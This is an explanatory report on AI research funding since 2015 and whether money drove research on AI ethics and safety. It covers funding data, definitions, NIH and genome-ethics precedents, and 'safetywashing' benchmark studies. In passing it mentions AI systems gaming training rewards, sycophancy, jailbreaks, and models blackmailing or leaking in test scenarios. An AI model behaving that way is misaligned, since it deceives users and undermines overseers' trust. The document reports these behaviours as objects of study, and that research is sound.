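# AI research funding and the attention given to AI ethics and safety since 2015

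## What counts as funding, attention, ethics and safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) research involves designing, training and studying computer systems that do things like recognise images, translate text or write software. Annual funding from companies, investors, governments and charities has grown many times over since 2015. Research on AI ethics and AI safety, two smaller fields, has grown too. AI ethics research deals with harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, and decisions for which nobody is accountable. AI safety research, in its narrow sense, deals with highly capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, serve malicious users or escape human control. It is hard to tell whether the money explains the growth of ethics and safety research, partly because people who measure funding, attention, ethics and safety do not all count the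 same things.

In December 2015 a group of technology investors and researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. In June 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early technical agenda for the field. The two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, began in 2018. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethics team, left the company in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models; she says Google fired her. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Britain and the United States each set up a state AI safety institute, and a network of such institutes met in San Francisco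 in November 2024. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey. Stanford HAI also reports that American federal policy moved toward deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

### Four sources of money

Companies' own research budgets are mostly hidden. Listed companies report their total research and development (R&D) spending to shareholders, but they need not disclose how much of it goes to AI, let alone AI safety. The best official source in the United States is a yearly business survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Companies must answer it, but the law keeps their answers confidential, so outsiders see only totals. NCSES's table for 2020, *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, puts AI research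 by American businesses at $20.6 billion, about nine-tenths of it paid for with the companies' own funds. NCSES flags that more than half of this estimate was filled in statistically to replace missing answers. The survey treats AI as a single technology, with no separate line for ethics or safety.

Venture investment is money that outside investors pay for a stake in a young company. Start-ups usually announce their funding rounds and commercial databases collect the announcements, but the terms can stay private, and nobody has to disclose what the money bought. (A round pays for chips, salaries and marketing as well as research.)

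Government grants are the most open of the four, though classified work stays out of the public record. The US National Science Foundation publishes each award's recipient, amount and abstract, so outsiders can sort grants by topic. Yearly totals are also public. A white paper by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a Washington policy group, cites a federal series on AI research spending for fiscal years 2019 to 2024. But AI spending can be hard to separate from other spending in budget documents. The yearly federal report behind Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*, for example, covers AI as one part of information technology.

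Philanthropic funding is only partly disclosed. American private foundations must list their grants in tax returns that anyone can read, and some also publish searchable databases. A rich individual who gives money directly to a research group does not have to disclose the gift.

These sources overlap, so adding them up counts some dollars twice. A start-up raises venture money one year and spends it on research the next. Companies also do research under government contracts and pay for work at universities.

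### What ethics and safety researchers study

AI safety and AI ethics have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy them. *Concrete Problems* recast that worry as engineering problems. Its five problems are systems that do damage while pursuing a goal, systems that collect their training reward without doing the task, systems whose work people cannot check often enough, systems that try dangerous actions while learning, and systems that fail when conditions differ from their training data. None of the five requires a superintelligence, which is one reason the field's boundary has been hard to define since.

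Ethics research drew on law, critical theory and the social study of technology, and on documented failures of systems already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites face-analysis software whose error rates differed by race and sex, and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra treatment. Safety researchers tend to see such failures as the result of a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask who chose the objective and who is harmed by it.

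Sources largely agree on what counts as ethics research but differ a lot on what counts as safety research. Silva and Oduro use the narrow sense (misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems) because the leading developers use it in their safety policies to decide which risks require action. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with as few bad side effects as possible. This includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. ETO's staff warn that no agreed definition exists and that readers should treat their numbers as estimates. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) limit "safety" to unintended harm and class deliberate attacks under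 "security". Under that definition, much work on jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a model to break its own rules, would not be safety research.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the narrow sense is a mistake. They count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which brings bias, misinformation and privacy into the field. Their practical argument is that a discipline's boundaries affect whom policymakers consult and which projects get priority, so an arbitrary boundary can leave real harms unaddressed. Their definition still leaves some ethical questions outside AI safety. They point out that questions about legitimate power, justice for people whom a system has already harmed, and transparency as a good in itself are not mainly about reducing harm.

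They may well be right about what the field should be, but a merged category is a serious problem for tracing the effects of funding. If safety research grew at the expense of ethics research, a combined count would show no change.

### How far the fields overlap

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the full output of the AIES and FAccT conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers came from an earlier review and from the websites of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories from two lists, one of 60 risks that ethics researchers study and one of 56 that safety researchers study. A paper counts as overlap if it fits a category from the other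 field's list.

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both worry that nobody understands how AI systems reach their outputs, that benchmarks are unreliable and results hard to reproduce, and that governance is too weak. They usually approach these problems differently. On benchmarks, ethics papers focus on whether a system treats groups fairly, while safety papers focus on whether it is robust, open to misuse or out of control. On governance, ethics papers focus on who can be held liable, while safety papers focus on technical reliability over a system's whole life.

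Elsewhere the two fields overlap little. Ethics papers cover algorithmic management of workers, data collection without consent, environmental costs, and how people can contest automated decisions, and they often involve the affected people in the research. Safety papers almost never do this. They cover tampering with reward signals, systems that improve themselves, and written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. This comparison probably overstates the difference somewhat, because the ethics sample would not have included fairness papers from general machine-learning conferences.

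Roytburg and Miller studied researchers rather than topics. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them with keyword lists and then a language model, and mapped who wrote with whom in the remaining 6,442. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The divide is real, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had a record that mixed both fields' vocabularies. Some of the distance between the fields also reflects weak connections among ethics researchers, since 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can be linked within five co-authorship steps, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers can.

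### The disputed border

Three topics cause most of the trouble for anyone who has to put each paper in one box.

| Topic | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Safety for language models and agents; a separate "reliability" class for narrow vision models | Safety | Safety |
| Interpretability | Safety if it gives insight into how models work; ethics if it explains decisions to the people affected | Safety | Safety |
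| Social bias in language models | Ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models | Ethics | Safety |

Robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile. It was on the 2016 agenda, which is a historical reason to count it as safety. But a vision model that works better on blurred photographs is also a better vision model in general, so a broad definition of safety would count ordinary engineering progress as safety work.

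The dispute over interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output, is about its purpose. Ethics and safety researchers can use the same technique for different reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can hold someone to account after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

Social bias in language models is hard to classify because it is an ethics problem that developers often address with safety methods. A developer may use the same tests and training to suppress racist output as to suppress instructions for making weapons. The choice of category greatly affects the counts. Only 27% of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety met Silva and Oduro's narrow definition.

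### Attention, level and share

Attention is the research effort that a topic gets. Nobody can observe effort directly, so researchers count papers. These counts miss some work, probably more in safety than in ethics, because new safety work often appears first as preprints or blog posts, and companies do not publish everything they do.

A paper count can answer two different questions. The level is the number of papers on a topic (or the number of dollars, when one is counting money). The share is that number divided by the total for AI. One rule connects them: a topic's share rises only if the topic grows faster than the whole field. In symbols, if a topic has T papers out of N, then

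new share ÷ old share = (growth factor of T) ÷ (growth factor of N).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI researchers publish 1,000 papers in one year, 50 of them (5%) about safety, and 10,000 papers a decade later. If 300 of the later papers are about safety, the level (the number of safety papers) has risen sixfold, but the share has fallen to 3%. With 500 safety papers the share is still 5%, and with 800 it is 8%. Someone who looked only at levels would report large growth in all three cases.

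The invented figure of tenfold growth is plausible. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) gives 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, nearly four times as many, but the share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Under a broader definition, safety papers more than tripled between 2022 and 2025 at the conferences that *Brainrot* (2026) covers, and their share rose from about 9% to about 12%.

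### Three claims about money and attention

People who say that funding "drove" ethics and safety research, or that it didn't, could have any of these claims in mind:

1. General funding, meaning money for AI research with no tie to ethics or safety, raised attention to ethics and safety.
2. Targeted funding, meaning money on offer only for a named topic, raised attention to that topic.
3. Attention came first and drew the money.

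The claim that general AI funding increases work on ethics and safety is nearly trivial if it refers to the amount of that work. If budgets pay for ten times as many AI researchers and the same small fraction of them choose ethics, the number of ethics papers will grow tenfold even if no one's priorities change. The claim is more interesting if it refers to the share of AI research devoted to ethics or safety, because then funding has to increase that work faster than it increases everything else.

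The claim about targeted funding is more specific. If it is correct, attention to the named topic should grow after the money arrives, and grow more among recipients than among similar researchers who received none. This comparison is essential because funders choose people who already care about the topic and might have written the papers anyway.

If attention led to funding, papers and public concern should increase before grants do. Dates alone cannot prove that it did, because a paper may appear a year or two after the grant that paid for it, and researchers sometimes start on a topic because they expect a funder to announce a programme.

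All three claims could be true at once, with funding and attention each increasing the other. The two could also rise together without either causing the other, if a common cause such as the release of ChatGPT raised both. The two comparisons of the fields cannot show whether either affects the other, because neither comparison contains funding data. Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide partly to separate funding streams but do not measure them, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of industry, philanthropic and state money among their open questions.

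## How money can change what researchers study: theory and evidence from other sciences

Money can change what researchers study in at least four ways. Established researchers may switch to a topic because a funder offers to pay for it (redirection). A growing field may attract newcomers with different interests from the people already in it (recruitment). Researchers may continue much the same work but describe it in words that funders like (relabelling). And whoever owns an expensive input, such as the computing power that trains large models, can choose which projects use it.

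The rival explanations are that attention drew the money (reverse causation) or that a common cause raised both. All six make different predictions.

| Explanation | When papers increase | Who writes them | What happens when the money stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection | A year or more after the grants | Researchers with earlier papers on other topics | Many go back to their old topics |
| Recruitment | Slowly, as newcomers finish their training | People with few or no earlier papers | Fewer newcomers arrive, but most of those already trained stay |
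| Relabelling | Almost at once, sometimes before the grants | The same people as before, using similar methods | The work continues under another name |
| Control of costly inputs | When the owner grants access | The owner's employees and collaborators | Work that needs the input stops, and cheaper work on the topic continues |
| Reverse causation | Before the money | People without dedicated funding | Papers fall less than the budget does |
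| Common cause | At about the same time as the money | Funded and unfunded researchers alike | Papers follow public interest in the event, whatever the budget does |

Predictions about what happens when funding stops depend mostly on how hard it is for researchers to change topic. Researchers who were redirected to safety can return to their old topic, but someone who spent a whole doctorate on safety has no other specialty, so the effect of recruiting new researchers should last longer than the funding. Sudden cuts, such as the US grant terminations of 2025, could help test this prediction.

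Timing is less reliable, because researchers may anticipate a funder. If they put "safety" in their titles before a call for proposals, relabelling looks like reverse causation. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the methods and the cited literature also changed. A common cause is easiest to detect among researchers who got no money, because their interest should rise too.

Whoever controls costly inputs can steer research without funding any particular topic. If a company lets outsiders examine the inner workings of its best model only for security tests, outsiders will write more security papers. How much this matters depends on the kind of research, because training a large model takes a lot of hardware but questioning one through paid online access does not. Five independent researchers ran safety tests on up to 22 models this way for *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang,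 Han and colleagues, 2026).

### What it costs to redirect a scientist

Some of the best evidence on whether money redirects research comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical scientists respond when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offers money for a named topic. Scientists often propose their own ideas to the NIH, but the agency also issues requests for applications. The requests Myers studied each set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children or therapy for opioid abuse. Myers matched the applicants to the papers they published before and after applying.

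He first had to measure how far each scientist would have to move. For this he used an algorithm that scores how similar two biomedical documents are, and compared each scientist's earlier papers with the text of each request. In simplified form, the score for documents a and b is

similarity(a, b) = sum over all topics j of w(j, a) × w(j, b),

where the weight w(j, a) is high if document a mentions topic j often and few other documents mention it at all. Two papers that both mention cancer once get little credit for it, while two papers that keep returning to the same rare virus get a lot.

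Myers then examined which scientists applied to which requests. His data contain 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a request, and the scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. Larger sums attracted more applicants, but similarity between the request and the scientist's earlier work had a larger effect. Depending on the version of the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying three to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, being in the top 1% for similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

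These choices show how much money scientists will pass up to avoid a given change of direction, so they can be used to estimate how much would make up for a larger one. Myers, in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimates that a scientist would want about $4 million in expected funding to accept a 30% change, which is a common size in his data. Expected funding is weighted by the chance of winning, so a one-in-two chance at $8 million counts as $4 million. No common type of NIH grant is that large. A typical request also offers less than that in total, so requests probably attract mostly scientists who already work close to the topic.

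Simply comparing winners with losers would not show whether winning changed what researchers did, because the winners may have had better ideas to begin with. To get around this, Myers used the way the NIH divides its work. Panels organized by scientific area judge the quality of proposals, while institutes with their own budgets, such as the National Cancer Institute, decide which to fund. Two equally good proposals can have different chances of being funded because they compete for money from different budgets.

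In a study of 29,488 ordinary grant applications and 4,949 targeted ones, a targeted grant made scientists publish more and moved their papers closer to the topic the funder had requested. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Targeted NIH grants did redirect scientists, but only for a while. Myers suggests that a lasting change of focus may take much larger sums. The grants may still be good value for the NIH, because the scientists who pursue them seem to be more productive, perhaps by enough to outweigh the extra cost.

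The $4 million figure could be too high or too low for other topics. NIH staff told Myers that they use requests to fill gaps in areas where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may avoid such areas for reasons unrelated to the cost of switching, in which case the estimate would overstate that cost. But Congress also presses the NIH to fund particular diseases, often after lobbying by patient groups, and some of those diseases may be unusually attractive to study, which would make the estimate too low.

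### Does this carry over to machine learning?

There seems to be no equivalent estimate for machine learning, and there are good reasons to expect a lower one. Myers points out that a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. A new biomedical topic may require new equipment, whereas a machine-learning researcher who moves from making a model more accurate to making it harder to fool can often keep the same software and chips. The mixed publication records that Roytburg and Miller found also suggest that many researchers are already close to both safety and ethics.

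Some moves would still be difficult. A computer scientist who wants to interview warehouse workers about the software that manages them, or to analyse who is liable when a system fails, needs skills that a computer science degree does not usually teach. Targeted funding should therefore draw machine-learning researchers into technical safety or the mathematical side of fairness more easily than into the parts of ethics that draw on law and sociology.

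Equipment is only one of the obstacles to changing topic. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that papers have less impact the further their authors move from their previous work. This "pivot penalty" appears across fields, career stages and funding contexts, and it has grown over time. A reviewer of an earlier version, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but raised other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journal editors want. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals rather than fields. That is a problem for applying the method to AI, because safety papers and other machine-learning papers often appear at the same conferences, so a researcher could change topic completely without appearing to move.

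Myers found that researchers already near a topic respond to funding first, and that many leave when the grant ends. This pattern is more likely to hold in AI than Myers's estimate of how much money it takes to make researchers switch topics. If machine learning researchers can change topics with little effort, a small grant will attract them more easily, but they will also find it easier to leave.

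### Growth without anyone changing topic

Recruiting newcomers avoids most of these difficulties, because they have no established specialty to give up. Consider a hypothetical field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 10 (1%) are about safety. If the established researchers' output stays the same and newcomers write another 1,000 papers, of which 100 (10%) are about safety, the safety share rises from 1% to 5.5% (110 of 2,000) even though nobody changed topic.

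More generally, if the share was s at the start, newcomers add g new papers for every old one, and a fraction r of the new papers are about safety, then

new share = (s + g × r) ÷ (1 + g).

The more the field grows, the closer its share gets to the newcomers' preference. If the field grew tenfold (g = 9) instead of doubling, the share in the example would reach 9.1%.

General AI funding paid for the newcomers, but it does not by itself explain all 100 of the extra safety papers. If the newcomers had been only as interested in safety as established researchers, they would have written 10 safety papers, and the share would have stayed at 1%. The other 90 papers required both the money and the newcomers' stronger interest. That interest could come from fellowships for safety students, which would be targeted funding, or from the release of ChatGPT, which would not. Counting papers by first-time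 authors can show that recruitment happened, but not why the newcomers chose safety.

Newcomers to a field face some barriers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes are less likely to get in if they try to change discipline. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three-quarters of this penalty, though the evidence is only suggestive. Those who change discipline and enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

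A computer science graduate who picks a safety topic stays within the discipline and should avoid this penalty, but a philosopher or lawyer joining a computer science department may face it. General AI funding mostly expands technical departments, so hiring might well favour safety and technical work on fairness over the rest of ethics.

### The Human Genome Project's fixed share for ethics

A funder can also reserve a share of a research budget for ethics. In 1988 James Watson, the new director of the Human Genome Project, unexpectedly announced at a press conference that the NIH should pay for research on the ethical and social implications of genomics. The resulting programme, ELSI ("ethical, legal and social implications"), began in 1990. Watson set its share at 3% of the project's budget and raised it to 5% in 1991, according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. *Challenges and opportunities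 for ELSI early career researchers* reports that Congress required the NIH to spend "not less than" 5%.

The money paid for a lot of research. According to *Adapt or perish?*, the programme made the NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics almost overnight. *We have never been ELSI researchers* lists four early priorities: privacy and fairness in the use of genetic information, the use of new genetic technologies in clinics, problems in how genetics research is conducted, and education of the public and professionals. A new academic field grew up around these questions, and its work led to some changes in policy. Canada, Australia and Britain started similar programmes.

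General funding most clearly raises attention to ethics when a fixed share of it is set aside for ethics. When the research budget doubles, so does the ethics budget, whether or not anyone has become more worried. But after the initial jump from almost nothing to 3% and then 5%, ethics gets more money without getting a larger share of the total.

It is harder to say how much of the new field would have existed without the programme, because there is no similar genome project without an ethics budget to compare it with. The genome project itself gave people reason to worry about genetic privacy and discrimination, so some scholars would have studied these topics anyway. Still, the investment was so large and sudden that it is hard to believe it had little effect.

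The criticism was mostly about the kind of attention the money bought. Some genome scientists thought the programme wasted project funds and feared that it would invite public scrutiny. Others treated it as an "unavoidable political tax", according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*. Watson's remarks encouraged this view. He said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked", and the legal scholar Lori Andrews reported him saying he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done".

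The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that the programme studied the social consequences of genetics too much and did too little to steer the research itself. As *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* explains, he also thought that a programme housed inside the genome project could not criticise it independently. Bioethicists similarly worried that they might become indebted to the project, and that ELSI money might draw scholars away from other urgent problems in medicine. A count of ethics papers would show growth in work on genetics, but it would not show whether scholars had lost their independence or neglected other problems.

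### New names for old work

Funders can also change the name of what they pay for. European programmes on the ethics of genomics used the label ELSA ("ethical, legal and social aspects", rather than "implications") until funders moved towards "responsible research and innovation". *Adapt or perish?* assesses this change. A researcher who adopts the new phrase in a grant application may have changed the project a great deal or not at all.

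Nanotechnology offered a larger opportunity for relabelling. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in 2000, defined its subject mainly by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Chemists and materials scientists had worked with particles, films and molecules of that size for decades, so many of them could truthfully call their existing work nanotechnology. The number of papers with "nano" in the title could then rise even if nobody ran a different experiment. Some of the growth was real, since the initiative also paid for new research centres and instruments. Separating new research from relabelling would require comparing what the same researchers did before and after they adopted the word.

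The same problem arises in AI. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting improvements in a model's general capability as improvements in its safety. The paper examines how many safety benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score) would let a developer do this.

For their main results, they took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's scores into one number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average along which the models differ most. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by this number matched the ranking by each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that a more capable model always scores as safer, and a negative correlation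 means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (for research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
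| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured capability. Scores on many of them also rose with the computing power used in training, with a correlation of 91.6% for QuALITY. Since computing power costs money, general AI spending can raise scores on such benchmarks without any safety research.

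The ethics benchmarks did better, as the three main tests of bias had low correlations with capability. But two others, BBQ Disambiguated and Winogender, had correlations above 75%. The BBQ paper presented BBQ Disambiguated as a point of comparison for its test of bias, yet Google DeepMind reported it as a measure of safety.

Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing: people assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and academics want to appeal to grantmakers. The third is a motive for relabelling research, but they offer no evidence about how common relabelling is. They tested models and benchmarks, not grant applications. Their results show that relabelling would be easy, which is some reason to suspect it happens, particularly where safety money is plentiful.

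### Replies and later tests

A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that summarises the Safetywashing study, objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI rather than the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety work, so capability and safety scores would rise together even on a perfect safety test. If developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the strong negative correlation for weapons knowledge could turn positive. The reader added that anyone could lower a correlation by choosing models that had received more safety training.

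One of the study's authors largely agreed, replying that the correlations do not establish a causal connection and may not hold for future models, but are a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow. The author also recommended comparing models trained in similar ways. This seems right, and it weakens the original result somewhat. A high correlation is a warning that a benchmark may reward capability, but confirming this would require holding safety training constant.

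Tests of newer models have mostly found weaker links between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents tend to take harmful actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and scores on LMArena (formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena), a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models on that measure and among the least safe. *PropensityBench* uses LMArena to measure capability, whereas Ren and colleagues treated it as an alignment benchmark and found a 62.1% correlation with capability.

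Wang and colleagues measured models' capability with knowledge tests and compared it with several kinds of behaviour. More capable models tended to be better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Capability had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks (+0.08). When Wang and colleagues added newer models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks changed to −0.16 and the one for jailbreaks to +0.34, but the samples were too small to establish a real change.

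They also found that the result can depend on a test's scoring method. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its official score correlated with general knowledge at +0.76, while the fraction of safe records a model correctly recognised correlated at only +0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score.

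Recent models still show a gap between capability and safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, GPT-6.1-sol was the most capable of 15 models by a clear margin, but it scored barely higher on avoiding harm than the much less capable Kimi-K2.6. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

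A developer cannot count on a bigger model to get a better safety score on benchmarks like these, so this form of safetywashing is harder. But a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks that researchers had already defined. They also warn that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. A researcher can therefore do new work, honestly call it safety research and improve a safety score without making people any safer.

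## How much money there was, and how much went to ethics and safety

OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025. Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder of safety research in the narrow sense outside the companies, gave about $73 million for it in 2022. The gap would remain wide after any reasonable adjustment for the different dates and definitions. The answers to finer questions, such as whether safety's share of funding has risen, depend heavily on what each figure includes.

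### Investors and companies

The longest series on corporate investment in AI comes from Stanford HAI, which uses records from Quid, a data firm. It totals private investment (such as venture capital), mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, and public share offerings in AI companies worldwide.

| Year | Corporate investment in AI (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 25.4 |
| 2016 | 33.8 |
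| 2017 | 53.7 |
| 2018 | 79.6 |
| 2019 | 103.3 |
| 2020 | 221.9 |
| 2021 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 581.7 |

The total grew 23-fold in ten years, despite falling by 44% between 2021 and 2023. That fall helps test whether general funding drives ethics and safety research. If it does, that research should have slowed at some point after 2021, unless something else, most obviously ChatGPT, offset the effect.

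These figures measure investment, much of which never reaches a researcher. Mergers and acquisitions made up $214 billion of the 2025 total, and in a takeover the money goes to the company's previous owners. Private investment came to $344.7 billion, of which a single OpenAI round accounts for up to $40 billion. Quid has no amount for 324 of the year's 5,505 private deals. It also leaves out the Chinese government's state-run guidance funds, which invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Because it records money flowing into companies, it misses what a firm like Google spends on its own laboratories out of revenue.

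Company accounts show research spending more directly. OpenAI's audited figures became public in June 2026, when the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them. The 2024 column below comes from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, a report in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. The 2025 column comes from ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026).

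| OpenAI's costs (billions of dollars) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly running the products) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.0 |

One company's research budget in 2025 was nearly as large as the $20.6 billion that NCSES estimated all American businesses spent on AI research in 2020. The four lines add up to the total, so there is no separate line for safety. Research and development presumably includes the salaries of OpenAI's safety researchers and the chips they use.

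Outsiders' breakdowns of other developers' costs have no category for safety either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divides company spending into computing for research, computing for customers, staff and a remainder. Computing for research made up 42% of Anthropic's costs in 2025, 45% of MiniMax's in the first nine months of that year and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch's figures for Anthropic are less reliable because they rest on press reports of the company's own projections.

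Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026. Its largest running cost in the first half of the year was compute and infrastructure, at $8.945 billion, up from $2.3 billion in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Press accounts of the prospectus give revenue, losses and computing costs but no figure for safety spending.

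It isn't clear what a figure for safety spending would mean at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's public-benefit purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Someone who takes that at face value could count the whole research budget as safety spending, while counting only the teams that look for misalignment would give a far smaller number.

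Outsiders therefore usually estimate company safety spending from the number of people:

safety spending ≈ full-time safety researchers × yearly cost of each.

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar estimated Google DeepMind's 2016 safety spending from the number of researchers. He thought it had between three and four full-time safety researchers at the end of the year and put the cost of each at $300,000, including overheads and computing, which comes to roughly $1 million a year. This method was tolerable when a safety researcher needed only a few graphics cards. It works badly for a team that trains large models to study how they go wrong, because most of the cost is in the computing and outsiders don't know who used it.

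### Government money

The best starting point for public funding is an OECD study by Yamashita and colleagues (2021), *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*. They searched project descriptions from 13 funding agencies in eight countries for terms that indicate AI. The funding they found rose about 17-fold, from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019.

Unlike the investment series, these figures measure research funding. But they cover only 13 of the agencies that fund AI, and they leave out China and classified military work. Searching for terms also does not reliably separate projects that develop AI from projects that merely use it, and projects that use it multiplied as AI tools spread through the other sciences.

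More recent totals from Stanford HAI, which count something different, show that the US government committed about $20.4 billion to AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. The European total is $3.7 billion, but it covers only contracts. Contracts often buy finished systems, while grants usually pay for research, so the European total omits the spending most relevant here and shouldn't be compared with the American one. European spending is rising quickly. In 2024, Britain committed 28% of its twelve-year total of $1.6 billion, and Germany committed 40% of its $505 million.

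These numbers don't belong in a single continuous series with the OECD's, but both are roughly a few billion dollars a year. In 2025 alone, private investors put 14 times as much into American AI companies as the federal government committed in those twelve years.

### Money aimed at safety

Farquhar's study is also the earliest careful count of safety money. He included organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk that a superintelligent machine would destroy humanity. He counted only the relevant part of an organisation's budget if it also did other things. The later figures in this table come from different people and cover different funders.

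| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending, almost all at two organisations |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Spending by the whole field, with rough estimates for companies |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, as a forecast |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Money from effective altruism, a movement of donors who try to do the most good per dollar |
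| 2022 | About $73 million | Grants by Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | About $7 million | Grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund |

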